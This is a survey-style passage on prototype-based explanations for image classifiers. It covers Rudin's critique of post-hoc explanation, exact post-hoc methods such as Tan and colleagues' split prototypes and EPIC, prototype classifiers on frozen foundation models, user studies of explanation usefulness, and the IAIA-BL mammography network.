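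## Post-hoc part-prototypes: a trained classifier split into prototypes

A twin-system leaves a network unchanged and explains it with a second system, so the explanation can differ from what the network computes. Rudin (2018, journal version 2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that every separate explanation of a black box has this flaw. Many designers of prototype networks cite her paper as a reason to build explanations into the network. But Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split the last layer of a trained classifier into prototypes without changing its outputs, so their post-hoc explanation is exact for that layer.

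### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is meant to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. If the explanation reproduced all of that behaviour, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which inputs those are.

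Agreement on the predictions would also not show that an explanation describes how the classifier works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. The model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Such a model has behavioural but not explanatory faithfulness.

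Rudin's other main claim is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. This is best supported for data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age. On records from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. As a general reason, Rudin conjectures that a finite dataset usually allows many models of nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can understand. The conjecture doesn't provide a method for finding that model.

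Rudin cites ProtoPNet as an image network whose explanations are its actual computations and whose accuracy is close to the original black box's. In Chen and colleagues' own results on birds, the best ProtoPNet is about two percentage points less accurate than the best black box.

### Replies to Rudin

Several philosophers accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate but deny that this makes them worthless. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend this view for medicine in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. The journal version, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, argues that an approximation can help doctors understand how a system behaves, make doctor and system more accurate as a team, and help doctors justify decisions that rely on the system. Experiments with people are needed to test whether explanations have these effects.

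In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli replies to Rudin. He argues that putting interpretability before completeness is broadly right, because explanations that resemble explanations of human action in certain ways are often enough to assess an automated decision. For example, a manager can judge whether a colleague had good reasons for refusing a loan without knowing what happened in the colleague's brain.

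*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* answers the charge that post-hoc methods work so differently from the systems they explain that they only rationalise. It draws on the philosophy of science, where false but simple models are common. For example, treating gas molecules as points without volume is wrong, but it helps people understand pressure. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that scientists often want to learn about nature rather than about the model, and an explanation can help with that even if it misses details of the computation. It also concedes that research on computational complexity has given Rudin's objection formal support.

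These replies are convincing when a user wants general understanding or better decisions on average. They help less when a doctor has to decide whether to trust one prediction, because the explanation for that patient may be wrong.

They also do not contradict Rudin's premise, which is narrower than it seems. It applies to a second model that stands in for the first, not to the same model written in another form. Rewriting a model can reveal its structure without changing it, just as writing 391 as 17 × 23 shows the factors without changing the number. Rudin allows for this when she says that a black box with a completely faithful explanation would have been interpretable to begin with. A designer with a finished network needs to know how much of it can be rewritten this way.

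### How a class vector becomes a sum of prototypes

In many image classifiers, the logit for a class is the dot product of the image's average feature vector and the class's weights, called the class vector. Taking the dot product at each grid position and then averaging gives the same number.

Tan and colleagues write the class vector $v$ as a sum of $k$ prototypes, usually three:

$$v = \tilde p_1 + \tilde p_2 + \dots + \tilde p_k$$

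For an image with $N$ grid positions and feature vectors $x_u$, the logit is then

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} x_u\cdot v = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} x_u\cdot \tilde p_i\Big)$$

Suppose each feature vector has two numbers, the class vector is (3, 1), and a photograph has two patches with feature vectors (1, 0) and (1, 2). The class vector might split into a head prototype (2, 0) and a wing prototype (1, 1).

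| | Patch (1, 0) | Patch (1, 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class vector (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Head prototype (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wing prototype (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In every column, the two prototypes' scores add up to the class vector's score. This holds for any photograph, because multiplying by a sum gives the same result as multiplying by each part and adding the results. Every logit therefore stays the same, as does the prediction.

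The difficulty is to find prototypes that also look like parts. Tan and colleagues do this for each class in three steps, starting with non-negative matrix factorisation. They collect the feature vectors of all patches from the class's photographs as the rows of a matrix $F$, and approximate it by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$F \approx EP$$

The $k$ rows of $P$ are the initial prototypes, and $E$ gives the amount of each prototype in each patch. For example, the prototypes (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) are enough to build the patches (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 3), because the third patch is the sum of the other two. The amounts cannot be negative, so prototypes cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. Tan and colleagues found the head, belly and wing with three prototypes per bird species, and also the legs and breast with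 five.

The next step multiplies each initial prototype $p_i$ by a number $\alpha_i$, chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to the class vector. In ResNet-34 a class vector has 512 numbers, and three prototypes cannot normally reproduce it. What remains is the residual:

$$R = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i p_i$$

An example with three features shows why the residual matters. Suppose the initial prototypes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the class vector is (3, 1, −2). The best multipliers are 3 and 1, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, −2). A patch with features (2, 1, 0) scores 7 with or without the residual. A patch from another species with features (2, 1, 3) also scores 7 without the residual, but only 1 with it. The best fit always leaves a residual perpendicular to the initial prototypes, so the residual doesn't change the score of a patch made up entirely of those prototypes.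 It changes the score through whatever else a patch contains, which can include features that tell similar classes apart.

The last step divides the residual into $k$ pieces $r_i$ and adds one to each scaled prototype, so that $\tilde p_i = \alpha_i p_i + r_i$. Any division would preserve the logits. Tan and colleagues look for one that also preserves the heatmaps:

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert \mathrm{Norm}(F p_i) - \mathrm{Norm}(F r_i)\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i = R$$

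Here $F p_i$ lists how strongly the prototype responds to each patch of the class's photographs. The normalisation removes differences in overall strength, because people looking at a heatmap mainly notice which areas are brighter than others. If the piece added to a wing prototype also responds mostly to wings, the prototype should still mark the wing.

The program chooses all pieces but one and sets the last to whatever remains of $R$, so the sum is exact. For three prototypes in ResNet-34, it must choose 1,024 numbers, and the search stops after at most 100 iterations. The division may therefore be far from the best one, but the logits are still exact.

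### Results on birds and on ImageNet

For CUB-200-2011, Tan and colleagues trained ordinary networks with a simple procedure and split each class vector into three prototypes, 600 in all. They compared their results with published figures for six part-prototype designs. Of these six, the table shows ProtoPNet and TesNet, which is one of the strongest. Each cell gives accuracy, consistency and stability as percentages. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same labelled part in different photographs, and stability measures whether it still matches that part after noise is added.

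| Backbone | ProtoPNet | TesNet | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 / 15.1 / 53.8 | 82.8 / 53.3 / 65.4 | 82.3 / 62.3 / 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 / 28.3 / 56.7 | 82.7 / 48.6 / 60.0 | 86.2 / 60.0 / 76.0 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 / 31.6 / 60.4 | 81.4 / 46.8 / 58.2 | 81.2 / 49.7 / 56.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 / 24.9 / 58.9 | 84.8 / 63.1 / 66.1 | 84.1 / 65.2 / 82.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 / 21.2 / 58.2 | 84.6 / 62.2 / 67.5 | 85.9 / 60.0 / 80.7 |

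The post-hoc prototypes are more consistent than ProtoPNet's with every backbone, and more stable with every backbone except VGG-19. They are also more consistent than TesNet's with four backbones and more stable with four. These results are surprisingly good for an explanation added afterwards, and they suggest that ordinary training already produces features that correspond to parts of birds.

The accuracies need more careful interpretation because they are those of the ordinary networks before splitting. TesNet is slightly more accurate than the split networks with three of the five backbones. The split networks are 3 to 8 points more accurate than ProtoPNet, but part of that lead comes from training. With every backbone except ResNet-34, Tan and colleagues' ordinary networks are 3.6 to 6.1 points more accurate than the ordinary networks that Chen and colleagues trained in 2019. Splitting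 a network also cannot make it more accurate, whereas a built-in design such as AMP can be more accurate than a plain network with the same backbone.

The advantage is clearer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The split ResNet-34 keeps its accuracy of 75.1 per cent. Tan and colleagues ran the published code with more classes and obtained 65.5 per cent for ProtoPNet and 63.4 for Deformable ProtoPNet, a version whose prototypes can adjust to a bird's pose. TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even when processing one image at a time. The older designs might do better with settings chosen for ImageNet, but building the cases in would then require the extra work of finding those settings.

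The guarantee holds only for networks that average their patch features before a single linear layer. Vision transformers often classify from a class token, a separate vector that gathers information from the whole image. The transformer in this test was 80.7 per cent accurate with its class token and 76.3 per cent accurate with averaged patches, the version that Tan and colleagues could split. Switching from the class token to averaged patches to get the explanation would therefore lower accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

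### What exactness buys

Three contributions account for the whole logit of a class, whereas the few matches shown in a ProtoPNet explanation make up only part of it. Comparing the predicted species with a rival takes only three more numbers. The heatmaps also add up to the logit, because every grid position contributes to it, so they satisfy the attribution axioms that ProtoPNet's maps violate.

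The prototypes can also be edited, which is unusual for a post-hoc explanation. Tan and colleagues describe a photograph of an oboe that the network misclassified. One prototype responded to long, thin pipes, and setting its contribution to zero corrected the prediction. Editing a prototype changes the original classifier, however, and one photograph does not show whether the edit would make other predictions worse.

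The explanation is exact only from the feature grid onward. The backbone's calculations remain opaque, and the heatmaps are enlargements of the same coarse grid, so they may not show the pixels that produced the scores. ProtoPNet shares both limitations, but it has the advantage that its training can shape the backbone's features to suit the prototypes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what the trained network has already learned to distinguish.

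The residual is a more serious problem because it carries much of the information that separates the classes. Tan and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy with the initial prototypes alone and then with the residual added.

| Network | 3 initial prototypes per class | 10 initial prototypes per class | With the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 16.4% | 28.4% | 75.1% |
| Vision transformer | 50.8% | 54.8% | 76.3% |

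With three initial prototypes, ResNet-34 loses more than three quarters of its accuracy. A user who sees a highlighted wing may conclude that the wing's appearance determined the classification, even though the added piece provided most of what distinguished the bird from similar species.

Some evidence suggests that the added pieces do not ruin the prototypes. On birds, consistency and stability did not fall after the final step, and with five or ten prototypes they rose. Dividing the residual in proportion to the multipliers gave the same predictions but far worse scores. Tan and colleagues' division therefore keeps most prototypes on one part each. But these scores measure where a prototype matches, so they cannot show whether it responds to the wing's bars, as the user may think, or to some other property of the wing.

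The scores also depend on how the class vector is split, while the logits do not. The class vector (3, 1) in the earlier example is also the sum of (5, −7) and (−2, 8). With this split, the two prototypes contribute −2 and 6 to the logit instead of 2 and 2. Both splits give the exact logit, but in the new one the first prototype counts against the class. The trained network calculates only the total, so nothing in it favours one split over the other.

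ProtoPNet is closer to case-based reasoning, because it has to compute an image's similarity to prototypes that come from real training patches. Tan and colleagues' method gives explanations of the same form but without the past cases, because its refined prototypes generally do not match any training patch. With a ResNet they often cannot, since the network's features are never negative while a refined prototype can contain negative numbers. The method's match score is also a weaker measure of resemblance, because doubling a patch's feature vector doubles the score even though the vector's direction stays the same.

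### EPIC: new axes for the same features

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) introduced another exact method, EPIC. They present it as the first to use prototypes for post-hoc explanation and do not cite Tan and colleagues' paper from the previous year. EPIC treats each of the backbone's features as a prototype and illustrates it with the five training images that activate it most. In an ordinary network these images often have little in common, because many features respond to the same patch.

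The method therefore multiplies every feature vector by a matrix $U$ and the class weights $A$ by its inverse:

$$A x = (A U^{-1})(U x)$$

The two changes cancel, so the logits stay the same. For example, a patch with features (3, 4) scores 10 for a class with weights (2, 1). Rotating the axes turns the features into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1), so only one feature is active and the score is still 10. EPIC's training adjusts $U$ so that the strongest patches for each feature come as close as possible to having only that feature active, while the network's original weights stay fixed.

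On ImageNet, ResNet-50 was 80.8 per cent accurate with or without EPIC. InfoDisent, which trains a new prototype classifier on a fixed backbone, reached 67.8 per cent. EPIC took up to 16 hours on one graphics card for the larger ImageNet models. Like Tan and colleagues' method, it works only with average pooling and a single linear layer.

EPIC's exact sum has many more terms than Tan and colleagues' because ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and an explanation shows only the few that contribute most. However, the full sum leaves no residual. The network again does not determine the choice of axes, since any invertible matrix would preserve the predictions.

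### New classifiers on frozen foundation models

Other designers keep a backbone frozen but train a new prototype classifier on top. The backbone is often a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images so that it can serve many tasks. The explanation is built into the new classifier, so it does not explain a classifier that was already in use.

In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) built the classifier ProtoFM by training 1.3 million weights on top of the foundation model DINOv2. ProtoFM uses 74 prototypes to classify 200 bird species, and about six for each prediction. They chose not to project the prototypes onto training patches because, in their view, people represent a concept either by many examples or by an abstraction from them, and a single patch is neither. They also note that the prototypes shown in such networks' explanations often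 account for less than half of the score, and propose reporting that share with each explanation.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) first learns a codebook of prototypes by moving each one towards the patches nearest to it, without class labels. It then learns non-negative weights between prototypes and classes. On birds, this gave 87.76 per cent accuracy with the full codebook but only 67.21 per cent with the ten most heavily weighted prototypes per class. Further training after the reduction raised accuracy to 86.07 per cent. In a frozen latent space, the information that separates the species seems to be spread over many prototypes. Tan and colleagues' initial prototypes similarly captured only a fraction of it.

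"Frozen" also needs a qualification for the vision transformer that Janusz and colleagues used for ImageNet, because that version was fine-tuned to classify from averaged patches instead of its class token. Zhu and colleagues find prototypes in a pretrained backbone and freeze both, but they train small blocks inserted between the original layers.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) leaves DINOv2 unchanged. It assigns every position in an image to exactly one of 1,024 concepts, with at most 16 concepts per image. A concept such as "wheel" does not specify the kind of wheel, so DisParQ adds a code for the part's appearance. Removing these codes lowers accuracy by 12.2 points. As with Tan and colleagues' residual, much of what matters is in the difference between a part and its prototype, but DisParQ at least records that difference separately.

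A small transformer then combines the interpretable concepts and codes into one vector for classification, so their contributions no longer form a simple sum. Pardyl and colleagues explain a prediction post hoc by removing one concept at a time and measuring how far the logit falls. The four most important concepts account for 56 to 100 per cent of these falls.

For medical images, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, turned prototypes into written rules. They clustered the feature vectors of normal and abnormal patches from endoscopy images, took the cluster centres as prototypes, and described each patch's similarity to them as low, medium or high. One rule classifies a patch as abnormal if its similarity to a certain abnormal prototype is high and its similarity to a certain normal prototype is low. The system needed 35 such rules for capsule endoscopy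 images, each with at most six conditions. It labels an image abnormal if at least half of its 196 patches are classified as abnormal.

The table compares each design with an ordinary classifier on the same type of backbone. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one.

| Design | Task | With prototypes | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
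| ProtoFM | Birds | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| ProtoFM | Cars | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| ProtoFM | Pneumonia on chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.861 | 0.884 |
| ProtoQuant, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| DisParQ | ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| DisParQ | Birds | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| DisParQ | Cars | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Fuzzy rules | Capsule endoscopy (AUC) | 0.80 | 0.83 |

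Most of the losses are between 0.2 and 3.3 points. This gives Rudin's claim about accuracy some support for images, although none of these designs makes the backbone interpretable. ProtoFM's apparent gain on cars is doubtful because Turbé and colleagues took the baseline of 88.2 per cent from an earlier publication, while Pardyl and colleagues obtained 93.2 per cent with an ordinary classifier on the same type of DINOv2 model.

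The choice of backbone can matter more than the rules or prototypes built on it. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also marked polyps in endoscopy images and measured how well the marked areas overlapped the correct ones, from 0 to 1. With a backbone trained on endoscopy images, the rules scored 0.82 and the best ordinary classifiers 0.84. With a backbone trained on ImageNet, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.72.

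High accuracy on a frozen backbone is also weak evidence that the prototypes' content matters. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) tested this on T-LESS, a dataset of industrial parts, by replacing prototypes made from scans of the parts with either random vectors or a shuffled set of the real prototypes. Accuracy on held-out images was 99.5 per cent with the real prototypes and 99.2 per cent with either replacement. The frozen features already separated the classes so well that better prototypes could add little accuracy, and the same may be true of other tasks where a foundation model's features do this.

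## User studies: what people can do with prototypes, examples and heatmaps

People may spot a network's mistake with the help of a rough explanation, yet get nothing from one that matches the network's calculation exactly. Researchers therefore test which explanations help by showing people an image, a prediction and an explanation, and counting how often they correctly judge whether the prediction is right.

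### HIVE: four kinds of explanation on the same tasks

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total. They tested two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had typically heard of machine learning or knew the basics.

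All four methods explained predictions for bird photographs from CUB-200-2011. The study hid the species names, and few people can identify 200 species by eye, so participants had to rely on the explanations. In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four different species and picked the species they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

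| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: accepted correct predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Agreement: accepted wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Distinction: picked the right species when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the network is wrong. However, no group judged predictions without explanations, because the species names had been removed and participants would have had no basis for judging. People may tend to believe a computer anyway, so these figures do not show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

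The difference between the first two rows is more informative, because it measures how well people could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Participants accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones by 19.6 percentage points with ProtoPNet, 18.0 with BagNet, 5.2 with Grad-CAM and 3.2 with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet helped most, and Grad-CAM hardly helped.

Yet Grad-CAM did best in the distinction task. This may be because people can often tell from its heatmaps which species the network predicted, whether or not the prediction is right. When it is right, identifying it is enough to succeed at the task. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four species the network had predicted. When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps still identified its prediction 53.6 per cent of the time, but they picked the correct species only 26.4 per cent of the time,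 about chance. Kim and colleagues did not run the distinction task on wrong predictions for the two prototype networks, so it is unclear whether prototypes would have done better there.

The results also varied widely between people. For ProtoPNet, the standard deviation in the distinction task was 30 points, so with 50 participants the average is uncertain by about eight points either way. Grad-CAM's lead over ProtoPNet is unlikely to be due to chance, but ProtoPNet's lead over BagNet could be.

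Kim and colleagues had to simplify the explanations from both prototype networks. For ProtoPNet, they showed participants the pairs of matching crops and left out most of the technical detail, so the study tested whether people could judge the resemblances, not whether they could follow the scoring. Even so, a ProtoPNet study took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as one for Grad-CAM.

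A full ProtoTree path overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the final version, participants saw the network's decisions up to the last two forks and then judged for themselves whether each remaining prototype was present, which led them to one of four species. They succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time. If the two judgements were equally hard and independent, people got each one right about 58 per cent of the time, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how such trees work and probably had more difficulty deciding whether a prototype matched.

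### Similarity ratings and the price of an explanation

Participants also rated how similar the matching crops looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06).

Kim and colleagues conclude that people and ProtoPNet judge similarity differently, but their study may have been too small to detect a moderate correlation between the two. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between photographs, so the study used a rank correlation, which was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. They were looking for a negative correlation, presumably because the best match has rank 1. Neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). However, these p-values fit a correlation calculated from only ten points, probably one for each of a species' prototypes, and with ten points even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant.

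At the end of the study, Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, 8.2 for a supermarket checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. By that standard, the loss of about two points in Chen and colleagues' tests was acceptable.

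Participants stated this preference about an imagined situation, and the explanations had helped them only modestly. Several said they had done worse than expected, and participants rated their own understanding lower after seeing their results. Kim and colleagues point out that the groups were small and the tasks were far from real use. They suggest a better test would involve people such as bird experts, who need the answer and can judge the evidence.

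### Davoodi and colleagues' criticism and their own study

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) object to several features of HIVE. Ratings on a fine scale are unreliable when people disagree about what each step means. The rectangles around matches can include parts of the bird that the network did not respond to. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by species, although most of these networks use all their prototypes at once. It tested only two prototype designs, both on the same dataset.

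They also object that HIVE scored people on picking the right species, although nothing suggested the participants knew the birds. This objection is less convincing, because Kim and colleagues chose unfamiliar species so that people would have to use the explanations.

Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They added ACE, which finds recurring image parts by grouping them by a trained network's features. They outlined the area of strong response instead of drawing a rectangle. Participants had to pass a qualifying test.

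Participants in the study judged whether a prototype marks a relevant, identifying part of its subject, and whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph show the same thing. They also saw a photograph's ten strongest matches and guessed which class the network had predicted.

| Design | Acceptable prototypes | Matches that looked similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
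| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |

SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet trained to have distinct, narrowly focused prototypes. Neither SPARROW nor Deformable ProtoPNet improved on the original ProtoPNet in any column, although both were designed to.

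In Davoodi and colleagues' study, people accepted nearly all of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes, but they judged less than half of any design's matches to be similar. The difference was clearest for ProtoTree. A prototype can clearly show a red chest while the network matches it with something else in the next photograph, which also fits the very low purity that Nauta and colleagues measured for ProtoTree. The low similarity of the matches supports HIVE's finding, and Davoodi and colleagues observed it without asking people for fine-grained ratings.

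The wording of the question also affects the results. Nauta and Seifert describe a study in which 15 people judged how useful prototypes were for identifying a class. The participants rated only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's as totally useful. A prototype may mark a sensible part of a bird without helping people identify the species.

The high scores in the last column show that people can follow how matches add up to a prediction, which is an advantage over an ordinary network, but they don't show that people understand the matches. Each match came with a confidence value and a number for its class. If eight of ten prototypes have the number 14, anyone can guess that the network chose class 14 without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes belong to several classes, so people couldn't simply count the class numbers.

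For this task, Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest matches were enough to give the network's original prediction. Ten were enough for most of ProtoPNet's predictions, so the number of matches that matter in practice is usually far smaller than the 314 in Soria and colleagues' guarantee. For ProtoPool, ten matches were enough for only 12 per cent of the bird photographs, and 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for 39 per cent.

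An accurate network can produce matches that look wrong. On the seven animal groups, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy with one prototype per class, although the matches barely resembled each other. This is partly because a network can classify a wolf correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the wolf prototype than to the other six, even if the two are far apart in absolute terms and people see no resemblance.

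### Retrieved examples, errors and trust

Post-hoc examples can also mislead people. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which 349 people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. A twin-system supplied similar training images as explanations. People who saw these images rated the network's errors as more correct than the other participants did.

The examples are partly meant to make errors easier to understand. But in this study they made people less likely to notice the errors, which someone checking the network's work needs to do. Ford and colleagues also varied how often the network was wrong. Once errors exceeded about 4 per cent, people trusted the network less and found it less reasonable.

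In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared retrieved examples with heatmaps. They recruited 320 people without special training and asked them whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was correct. About half judged ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the rest photographs of 120 dog breeds. One group saw only the label and the network's confidence. The other groups also saw either a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

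The retrieval method compared features from the network's last convolutional layer, without COLE's weighting by contribution. Before every question, all groups saw three random training photographs of the predicted class. Since everyone already knew what the class looked like, any benefit of the nearest neighbours came from their similarity to the query.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
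|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours were the most accurate, and their lead over people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps was statistically significant. Grad-CAM did no better than a heatmap from a separate program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier. Heatmaps for right and wrong labels often mark the same object, so they give people little help in judging whether a label is right. A neighbour can reveal a mismatch, as when the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet and the retrieved lorikeets had a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

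People classifying dogs were significantly less accurate when shown the neighbours than when shown the confidence score alone, probably because retrieval searched only the predicted breed. If the network confuses two similar breeds, the closest photographs of the wrong one look almost exactly like the dog being classified, and someone who doesn't know the difference takes them as confirmation. The same photographs might have helped a dog breeder. Ford and Keane's later method for Kannada digits addressed this problem by choosing more typical examples.

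The proportion of errors in a study also affects which explanation performs best. To measure whether people notice mistakes, experimenters have to include many. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), a twin-system study that compared familiar with Kannada digits, had an error rate of 43 per cent. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because of deliberate, barely visible changes to the photographs. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 33 per cent in this study, but about 73 per cent at the network's normal accuracy on ImageNet.

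Nguyen and colleagues therefore recalculated the results for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. For dogs, people with nearest neighbours did best, at 82.9 per cent. A rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence reached 81.1 per cent, and all the other groups did worse. The neighbours had probably encouraged people to accept labels, which helps when most labels are right. On ImageNet, the rule was 80.8 per cent accurate, and people who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8 per cent. Adding a heatmap raised this to up to 88.8 per cent. About half of the improvement over the rule came from adding a person, without any visual explanation.

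A follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers gave a similar result for ImageNet. The six who used nearest neighbours were 76.7 per cent accurate, and the five who used Grad-CAM 68.0 per cent. These groups are too small to show how much expertise changes the comparison.

### IAIA-BL: a prototype network for mammograms

Designers cite medicine most often as a field that needs explanations. Explanations are also harder to test there, because few people can judge the images. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms (breast X-rays). When they first tried the original design, its accuracy looked good, but its prototypes responded to areas unrelated to the disease.

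They made three changes. The first uses a radiologist's markings on 30 images to show the network where to look. The radiologist marked the relevant parts of a mass's margin, its outer edge, and a new loss term penalises prototypes that respond elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{fine}} = \sum_i \Big( \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{own}} \lVert m_i \odot a_{ij}\rVert + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other}} \lVert a_{ij}\rVert \Big)$$

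Here $a_{ij}$ is the map of prototype $j$'s similarity to each part of image $i$. The mask $m_i$ is 0 in the marked area and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the map and mask position by position. Suppose a prototype responds with 6 at a marked position and with 3 and 4 at two unmarked ones. If the prototype belongs to the image's class, the mask removes the 6 and the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a prototype from another class, all three responses count and the penalty is √(6² + 3² + 4²), or about 7.8. For training images without detailed markings, training used the rectangle around the whole mass as the marked area.

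The second change is that IAIA-BL averages a prototype's nine highest similarities out of 196, whereas ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. A feature that recurs around a margin therefore counts for more than a single good match. Averaging also makes training steadier, because a small shift in the best match has less effect.

The third change divides the prediction into two steps. The network uses 11 prototypes to score three types of margin: circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct and spiculated (with thin spikes). It then estimates the probability of cancer from these scores alone:

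$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{-16\,s_{\text{circ}} - 10\,s_{\text{ind}} + 6\,s_{\text{spic}} - 155}{100}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. With invented scores of −10, −5 and 20, the sum is 160 + 50 + 120 − 155 = 175, and the probability is $\sigma(175/100)$, or about 85 per cent. Radiologists already describe masses by their margins, so they can check the first step against their own reading. Barnett and colleagues argue that a probability alone would help little, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2 per cent chance of cancer.

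The table compares IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and an ordinary network on 78 test images. Activation precision is the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that lie in the area the radiologist marked.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of margin (AUC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Activation precision, whole mass | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Activation precision, relevant margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

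For cancer itself, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use the whole image and 0.91 for the radiologists' own estimates. With so few test images, the differences in AUC are uncertain.

Activation precision improved a lot, but only IAIA-BL had the markings, and its training rewarded almost exactly what the measure counts. The measure also relies on enlarged similarity maps, which Wolf and colleagues showed can highlight the wrong pixels. The comparison with ProtoPNet is still a clear warning that a network with built-in prototypes can use irrelevant parts of an image. Someone had to notice the problem and supply the markings. Barnett and colleagues left studies with radiologists to future work, so these results don't show whether IAIA-BL improves anyone's diagnosis.

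### The EEG study with medical staff

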